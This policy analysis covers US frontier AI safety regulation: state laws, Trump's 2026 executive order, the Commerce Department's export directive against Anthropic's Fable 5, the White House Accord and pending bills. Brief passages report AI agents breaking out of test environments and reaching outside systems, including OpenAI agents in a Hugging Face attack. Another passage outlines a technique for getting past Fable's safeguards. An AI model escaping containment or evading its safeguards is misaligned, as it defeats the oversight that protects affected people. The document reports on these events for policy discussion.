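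A more important difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write regulations, while SB 53 gives California's agencies no comparable general power. The New York office may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having companies send it their frameworks or information about what happened after an incident. New York's rules could therefore become stricter without another vote in the legislature, though the office might choose to do very little.

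Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact details, but not whether a model is safe. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. CSIS found that the law has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027, but does not require developers to have a framework or hire an auditor until January 1, 2028.

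Each year, a large developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has complied with the law's transparency section, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on its findings.

The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. To protect its secrets, the company may make the auditor read these documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. The auditor then writes a report that describes and explains any material deviations from the law and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

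If Larkfield skipped its second round of tests and wrote a vague report about the model, California's attorney general might never find out unless an employee came forward. An auditor in Illinois could ask for the test records and discover that they don't exist. The auditor could also examine an ambiguous promise, like the one in OpenAI's framework, before the company's interpretation became established practice.

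The audit has two main limitations. First, the company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient, even with the restrictions on payment. Second, the auditor checks whether the company kept its promises but doesn't judge whether those promises are adequate. Larkfield can pass by running a single easy test if that is all its framework contains.

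The three laws compare as follows.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same thresholds |
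| **Testing** | No specific test; large developers must run the tests their frameworks promise | No specific test; large developers must run the tests their frameworks promise | No specific test; from 2028, large developers must run the tests their frameworks promise |
| **Publication** | Framework and a report on each new model | Detailed framework and a report on each new model | Framework and a report on each new model, with machine-readable summaries of risk assessments |
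| **Audit** | None | None | Annual and independent |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks |
| **Maximum penalty for large developers** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

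### Required tests and required disclosure

SB 1047 would have directly required safety testing. The three laws that passed directly require disclosure, but they require testing only through the developer's framework. The Illinois statute requires an audit of compliance, but the auditor doesn't have to test the model. CSIS nonetheless describes Illinois as having made third-party evaluation a hard obligation.

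A developer probably can't avoid testing altogether, because its framework must describe how it assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and its reports must summarize those assessments. But the developer can choose which tests to run, how hard its testers try to bring out a model's abilities, and what result counts as a pass.

For example, Larkfield could promise to test whether its model can break into a hospital network by itself, but give the testers only two days. If it runs the test and reports the result accurately, it has apparently complied with SB 53. A reader of the report could criticize the short test only if Larkfield's summary includes the test's length, which SB 53 doesn't expressly require.

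A developer that offers the same model in Europe must still meet the AI Act's standard for evaluations, whatever its American framework promises.

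## How voluntary is the US government's testing program?

No federal law requires a frontier developer to test a model for severe risks or to let the government examine it before release, but five of the largest developers give the government access. Officials can't fine a company for declining, but every developer deciding whether to cooperate now knows that they can force it to withdraw a model. In June 2026 they forced Anthropic to withdraw two, including one with safeguards that the government had helped to test.

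### The executive orders of 2023 and 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, did require some developers to report to the government. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, as AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* notes. But one part relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. A developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, its protection of the weights and the results of its safety tests. It didn't need permission to release the model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

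Trump returned to the subject after Anthropic's Mythos showed how well a model could find software flaws. A draft order that Politico published in May 2026 would have given agencies 90 days with a model. PPC Land reported that Trump postponed the signing after objections from industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and that the final version cut the period to 30 days. A commentary in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, said that the two versions were otherwise practically the same and that people still feared the voluntary system would become mandatory.

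Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, number 14409, on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides which models cross it. The label depends only on hacking ability, so a model could be excellent at designing pathogens and not be covered. The agencies also had to design a framework that developers could join voluntarily.

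The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to its section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves all powers agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

### A model's path through the review

Suppose that Larkfield, the fictional developer with the hospital-hacking model, decides to take part. The order describes roughly this path:

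1. While the model is still in development, Larkfield asks the government whether it is a covered frontier model.
2. The NSA's director decides, using the classified tests and consulting other officials. The government shares its assessment with Larkfield "as appropriate".
3. If the model is covered, Larkfield gives agencies access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its secrets.
4. Larkfield and the government choose "trusted partners", perhaps a hospital chain and a bank, which get the model early and can use it to strengthen their defenses.
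5. Larkfield releases the model to everyone else when it chooses.

The government doesn't approve the model at any of these steps, whatever the tests find.

The 30 days in the order come before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", which can be well before the public launch. News reports often describe them as the period before a model's release, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* did in September. If Larkfield plans to give its partners the model on March 31 and the public on April 21, the government's access could start on March 1, 51 days before the launch. The 30 days are also a maximum, so Larkfield could offer three days and still be within the terms of the order.

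### The unpublished August framework

The agencies finished the framework on time, and the White House arranged to discuss it with companies on August 4, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order had told agencies to design the framework with developers. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way.

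*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced American models. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*), and had still published nothing by September 10. CBS News noted that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even admit that one took place.

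Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign hackers would learn which attacks worry the agency most. But the government could publish the threshold without the tests, so that developers could predict whether their models would face review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have for decades stated the length of encryption key that triggers a control, while the government's methods of assessment stay classified.

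De Mooy, a policy consultant who accepts the basic idea of reviewing models before release, also asks what happens on day 31 if officials are still worried. The order doesn't cover this. She proposes that the company be free to release the model unless the government cites a legal power to stop it and gives its reasons. This would make it much harder for a voluntary review to become an indefinite delay.

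### CAISI's agreements with five developers

Developers were already submitting models to CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, under separate agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

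By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weakened safeguards or none. An ordinary version may refuse to write an attack, and testers would then learn little about whether it could write one. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI also covers biological and chemical weapons, which the June order leaves out.

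CAISI hasn't listed the models it tested, so most of what the public knows comes from the developers.

| Model | Government involvement before full release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI confirmed that it provided the model for national security testing | Released |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic says the government helped test its safeguards for weeks | Released in June, suspended on June 12, restored on July 1 |
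| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI delayed the full launch at the government's request | About two weeks with vetted partners only |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company submitted it for review | Release began on September 3 |

The GPT-5.5 entry comes from Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. Only Astra was released after agencies finished the August framework. Altman called its review "productive", but nobody has published the reviewers' findings.

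CAISI's position is weak. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that it has no permanent basis in law, so an administration could reshape it at will. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as director after four days, amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic. De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

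### The June 12 directive against Anthropic

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards so that the general public can use it. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either one. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

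The two sides disagree about what went wrong. In the government's account, which comes from Sacks and is described in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, showed officials a way around Fable's safeguards that could make the model usable as a cyberweapon. Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused.

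Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company argued that no developer can yet make a model impossible to trick, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

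Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate without the full technical evidence. But Anthropic had cooperated before the launch, and that gave it little protection.

The letter imposed an "is informed" requirement, in which Commerce privately notifies a company that it needs a license to export something. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

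It is doubtful that the law allows this. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but Fable's users receive only answers to their questions, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce itself has said that potential access to a technology isn't a release of it. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls don't cover it.

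Commerce's best reply is probably that access may eventually transfer much of the technology through distillation, in which a foreign company asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign developers of doing this. Distillation is a good reason to worry about access, but it doesn't settle whether Congress gave Commerce authority over access.

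One company sued over the directive on June 23. Three days later, Commerce let organizations on an approved list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Commerce withdrew the controls entirely on June 30, so the courts may never rule on them.

In return, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models" (The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). Lutnick also said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). For those 18 days, Fable was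 in a similar position to a product awaiting a license.

The government can therefore take a model off the market quickly, at least if the company would rather comply than fight in court. But this power is badly suited to safety testing, because the government can't use it to make a company run an evaluation or reveal the results. It also formally restricts only foreigners, so a developer that could verify its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, however dangerous the model was.

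### What refusing would cost

Even before June 12, developers had reasons to agree to testing. One day before CAISI announced its May agreements, news broke that the administration was considering mandatory reviews. In March, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, and Trump called for phasing its tools out of government. A federal judge later called the label "Orwellian". That dispute wasn't about testing, but it showed other developers how the government might treat a company that refused its demands.

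OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were under restriction. Altman said extensive testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to the government picking the customers. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organizations have approved access, and there are no published criteria for getting on the list. The choice of customers has commercial effects, since a security firm left off the list would get a better tool later than its competitors.

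There is also some evidence that participation is voluntary. On June 24, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that Meta had not joined the reviews and that the White House was urging it to. A large developer could evidently stay out for weeks after its rivals had signed up, though under public pressure.

The pressure may also grow without further government action. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warns that voluntary frameworks tend to become standards of care, the precautions a court expects of a reasonable company. If Larkfield skips the review and its model then helps shut down a hospital, the hospital's lawyers will ask why Larkfield didn't do what its competitors did.

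A company can refuse to take part in the program without breaking any law. But refusing is much harder for a company that wants to launch a powerful model on a particular date, because it knows that officials have an untested but effective way to interfere.

### The White House Accord and its timetable

On September 29 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The June order offers developers a government review. The Accord relies on the companies and the auditors they hire. Its wording, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces, contains four layers:

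1. **Internal controls** monitor models during training and use, in areas such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they identify.

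The wording on unintended access is clearly a response to the summer's break-ins. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed tests in which models reached outside systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The Accord had no dates at first. On December 3, administration officials met the companies and agreed on some, CNA (2026) reported.

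| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for the internal controls; aim to have the board committee meet and review compliance |

The order of these steps is a little strange. The companies may hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards to audit against, and the board committees may meet before the auditors have had time to find much.

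The Accord also leaves out most of what would make it enforceable. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it has no penalties, no supervising agency and no technical standards for the audits. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. Suppose Larkfield signs, and its auditor finds that the company's monitoring missed the hospital break-in. Larkfield has promised to fix the problem, but it decides what counts as a fix and may release the model in the meantime. It doesn't have to publish the audit. Illinois will require a published summary and a redacted report, but not until 2028, so the Accord at least brings auditors into these companies a year earlier.

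The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. This could get them into legal trouble, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Private plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### The case for self-policing

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. His administration argues that burdensome regulation would stifle American innovation, and it wants the country to stay ahead of China. Another argument for self-policing is that the companies understand their models better than any regulator does, and detailed rules go out of date quickly. Six companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of a meeting, far faster than Congress usually moves. Meta's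 chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the controls and audits should make people more confident that the technology will work as intended.

Critics reply that the public can't check any of this. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group that asked the White House to release the August framework, said the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. De Mooy worries that a process built on White House discretion will become permanent without any outside input. Anthropic, which signed the Accord, has said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

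The critics seem to have the stronger argument. Companies also promised the White House outside testing and better security in 2023, and Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what the companies had promised. Nothing in the Accord would make a company's failure more visible this time. Self-policing is still a sensible way to start quickly, and CAISI's 40 evaluations show that useful testing can happen without a law. But the signatories themselves accept that it may make sense to turn the measures into law as the technology evolves, and Congress is considering a bill with many of the same elements.

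### Deception law and the FTC investigation

Companies face no penalty for breaking the Accord itself, but they might face one for lying about whether they complied. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. It has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone.

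The FTC has used this power before, when it charged Facebook with breaking its promises about users' privacy. Facebook settled in 2012 by accepting an order that governed its future conduct, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion over charges that it had violated that order. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception under Section 5, only for violating an order that follows.

If Larkfield told hospitals that an independent auditor had checked its controls when it had never hired one, the FTC would have a strong case. If Larkfield said only that it "aims" to hire one, the case would be weak. A promise deep inside a safety framework falls in between, because the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, most of whom have never read it. If Larkfield publicly withdrew the promise before breaking it, there might be no deception. California's law has much the same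 gap.

On September 30 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had been under way for weeks. The investigation may end without a case.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4 to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI. The others are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Ferguson may therefore have to decide whether to bring a case against companies whose success he is also supposed to promote.

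The group must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about February 1, 2027. The Accord's last deadlines fall one day earlier, so the four officials will probably have to write their report before they know whether the audits work.

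## Will Congress make testing and disclosure mandatory?

Congress is unlikely to require testing or disclosure before the end of 2026. In 2027 it would have to get any such law past a president who wants the companies to regulate themselves. Members of both parties have proposed bills to require either testing or disclosure, but none had passed either chamber by early December. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't become law by then.

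### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on July 23. Under its text, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties grow with its size:

- Any company that trains a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
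- A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, with revenue above $50 million in that time, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year to check that it did.
- A developer that has spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, must also hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department.

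The state laws apply their heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The federal bill would also cover a start-up that spends billions but sells only $20 million a year, though a start-up with nothing to sell would still be exempt.

The bill would also give companies less control over what their frameworks contain. A new under secretary of commerce would write minimum requirements for the frameworks. The verification organization would then judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, while an auditor in Illinois will check only whether a company did what it promised. "Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is loose because two honest evaluators could disagree widely about how much medical progress justifies a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster.

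Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, is in the top tier. Its verifier concludes that the safeguards are too weak and recommends better ones. Larkfield and the Commerce Department get this report at the same time. Larkfield has 14 days to describe what it will do, the verifier has another seven to say whether that is adequate, and the department gets the verifier's opinion within 30 days of the original report. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy.

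But the bill would not penalize Larkfield for releasing the model against the verifier's advice, unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order. Larkfield could, however, face fines of up to $1 million a day for withholding records from the verifier.

The commerce secretary could issue such an order if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. Defying an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

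This power would be much clearer than the export-control letter that Commerce used against Anthropic in June. A company could get a hearing at which Commerce had to justify its order. The bill would also make this procedure the only way the federal government could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might get around that by citing a smaller danger. The bill's thresholds for catastrophic risk are the same as those in California's law, and the flaw that officials saw in Fable 5 may not have met them.

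The bill's definition of an incident is broader than California's. It includes any loss of control of a model, even if nobody gets hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. Rep. Lori Trahan's office quoted a Republican co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, calling the attack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the bill would keep the incident report confidential. The Commerce Department and any state attorney general who had asked for such reports would see it, and Congress and the president would get an anonymized annual summary.

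Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and preempt only weaker state laws. It would also add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to do most of the work of developing its successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She published a summary on November 19 but no bill text.

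### Government tests before release

The American AI Security Act would make the voluntary review in Trump's June order mandatory. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced it on November 10. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial change. The agency would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

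If Larkfield handed over its model on March 1, the NSA would have until March 31, or April 30 with an extension. Larkfield would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. The bill therefore comes very close to requiring a license, except that Larkfield could go ahead with the release if the agency missed its deadline.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. This is a good argument for tests involving classified attack methods, but a weaker one for sending every major update through one agency. Developers release new models every few months, and some updates fix security problems that shouldn't wait 60 days.

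Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want to put the Energy Department in charge of testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers above a compute threshold submit models for testing before release, with steep daily fines for refusing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September the two senators pressed their leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter that Solender (2026) first reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

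### A kill switch, a duty of care and some principles

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran wrote the AI Kill Switch Act to make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down. It would not require any testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that companies would have 15 days to tell the Department of Homeland Security about a covered incident, and that the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

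Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill probably wouldn't have covered that attack. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents broke out during a test. It also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and the agents were using a model that OpenAI had not released. Finally, the bill covers a system only if its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If "system" means a particular model, the newest and most capable models would be exempt until they had been on sale for some time.

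In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the government could block the release of some models, subject to challenge in federal court, and that the bill would override state AI laws. A duty of care is more flexible than a list of tests, but developers may not learn what it requires until a court or regulator decides that they did too little. As of mid-September, the senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz has talked about "independent judges".

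Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, isn't part of those talks and released her own principles on October 7. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide said government experts would test whether a model could help design a nuclear or biological weapon, and private testers might examine whether AI agents deceive their operators. The standards agency NIST would set the rules, testing would be continuous, and independent auditors would check compliance. The principles leave the penalties undecided.

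Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy released an outline of their own legislation in November. Jacobs and Beyer had already joined Lawler on the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. That bill would have the Federal Trade Commission set mandatory rules for what companies publish about training data and algorithms, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. A stricter proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

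The main proposals compare as follows as of early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who tests or checks | Who sees the results | Can the government block a release? | Effect on state law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developer and outside auditor; licensed verifier for the largest companies | Commerce Department; the public gets summaries and redacted reports | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Ceiling on disclosure, audits and incident reporting | In House committees |
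| Trahan's rework | Adds audits covering recursive self-improvement | Adds disclosure on the same subject | No change reported | Floor | Summary only |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | NSA | Yes, generally until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations | No override reported | In House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No required tests | Homeland Security gets incident reports | It can order a shutdown after an incident | No override reported | In House committee |
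| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft | In dispute | Undecided | Yes, subject to court challenge | Overrides state AI laws | Under negotiation in September |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Energy Department | Yes, if the developer doesn't take part | No override reported | Awaiting a vote |
| Cantwell's principles | Government and independent testers | The public learns about risks and safeguards | Undecided | No override reported | No bill text |

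### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

The hardest disagreement is over whether federal law should preempt stricter state rules. A federal ceiling would bar states from requiring more of developers than Congress does, while a federal floor would displace only weaker state rules.

Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state rules for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace the California, New York and Illinois laws. The later FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, but dropped the three-year limit.

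The July bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. A state could argue that a duty already in force when Congress acts isn't new, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. California could still use its general business laws, as it did when it sued OpenAI in November, and its whistleblower rules would probably survive.

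Supporters of a ceiling in both parties want companies to follow one set of rules. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, praised the bill for replacing a patchwork of fifty states with uniform standards. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out. Most of the 131 state AI laws the association counted in 2025 have little to do with catastrophic risk, so the FRONTIER Act's narrow clause would leave them in place and save much less.

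Opponents reply that states acted because Congress didn't, and that states can respond faster to new dangers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, told a panel on December 1 that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The July bill has no time limit, so his objection applies to it even more strongly. But Fiefia also thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and those risks are most of what the bill covers. On the same panel, Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections. States would then have less reason to add their own, and courts could settle any direct conflicts.

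Differences between state laws on frontier safety don't burden companies much yet. New York and Illinois largely copied California's thresholds, and a company can meet all three deadlines for reporting incidents by meeting the shortest. The industry's argument would be much stronger if twenty states wrote conflicting rules. Even so, a good federal standard that states can't exceed could protect the public better than a federal minimum that never becomes law.

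### What would happen to the Illinois audit

If Congress enacted the original FRONTIER Act on March 1, 2027, then on the sponsors' reading Illinois could never enforce its annual audit requirement, which starts in January 2028. Larkfield would instead have until March 1, 2028 to hire an auditor under federal law.

The two audits are very similar, down to the ban on financial ties and the 30-day deadline for publishing a redacted report. The federal auditor would check compliance with the framework, while the Illinois auditor must check compliance with the law's whole transparency section. But the federal penalties could be far higher. Illinois can fine a company at most $1 million for a first violation. Under the federal bill, each day counts as a separate violation, so hiring an auditor 30 days late could cost Larkfield up to $30 million. Illinois's attorney general could also sue under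 the federal law after opting in to receive its reports.

Illinois would therefore lose fairly little from a ceiling at first, but it would lose more later if the audits didn't work. Suppose that by 2029 the auditors have proved lenient, because the companies choose and pay them, and Illinois wants to appoint them itself. A ceiling would forbid this, and the state would have to wait for Congress or the Commerce Department to act.

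Under Trahan's floor, Illinois could keep its audit if it is more protective than the federal one, and could make it stricter. Someone would have to decide what "more protective" means, because the Illinois audit examines more of a company's duties while the federal one covers companies with less revenue. If both survived, Larkfield would need two audits, although one firm could probably do most of the auditing for both.

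The Senate draft would override state AI laws, so it would probably end the Illinois audit. The American AI Security Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill deal with other duties, so the audit could probably continue under them. Cantwell also wants independent audits, but the effect on the Illinois audit would depend on how she turned her principles into a bill.

### The December 2025 order against state laws

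President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money.

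The order can't repeal a state law, and it doesn't appear to have led to a court ruling against one. The closest case was in Colorado, where the Justice Department and xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced the act in May, before any court had ruled, with a version based mostly on giving people notice. The lawsuits may have hastened that decision. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal rules. EPIC says the commission has no such authority.

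Political pressure has helped stop a state AI bill at least once. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that Fiefia's frontier AI bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate after clearing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce the bill. California, New York and Illinois still have their frontier AI laws.

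### Votes needed in the new Congress

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to Lau and colleagues. A House majority is 218, so they can pass a bill there without Republican votes.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate and overcome a filibuster, so even if all 56 Democrats agree, they need four Republicans. Four Republicans have already worked on AI safety bills, but they want different things. Hawley supports mandatory government testing. Todd Young sponsored a bill that would have the government develop voluntary testing standards. Thune and Cruz have been negotiating a bill that would override state laws.

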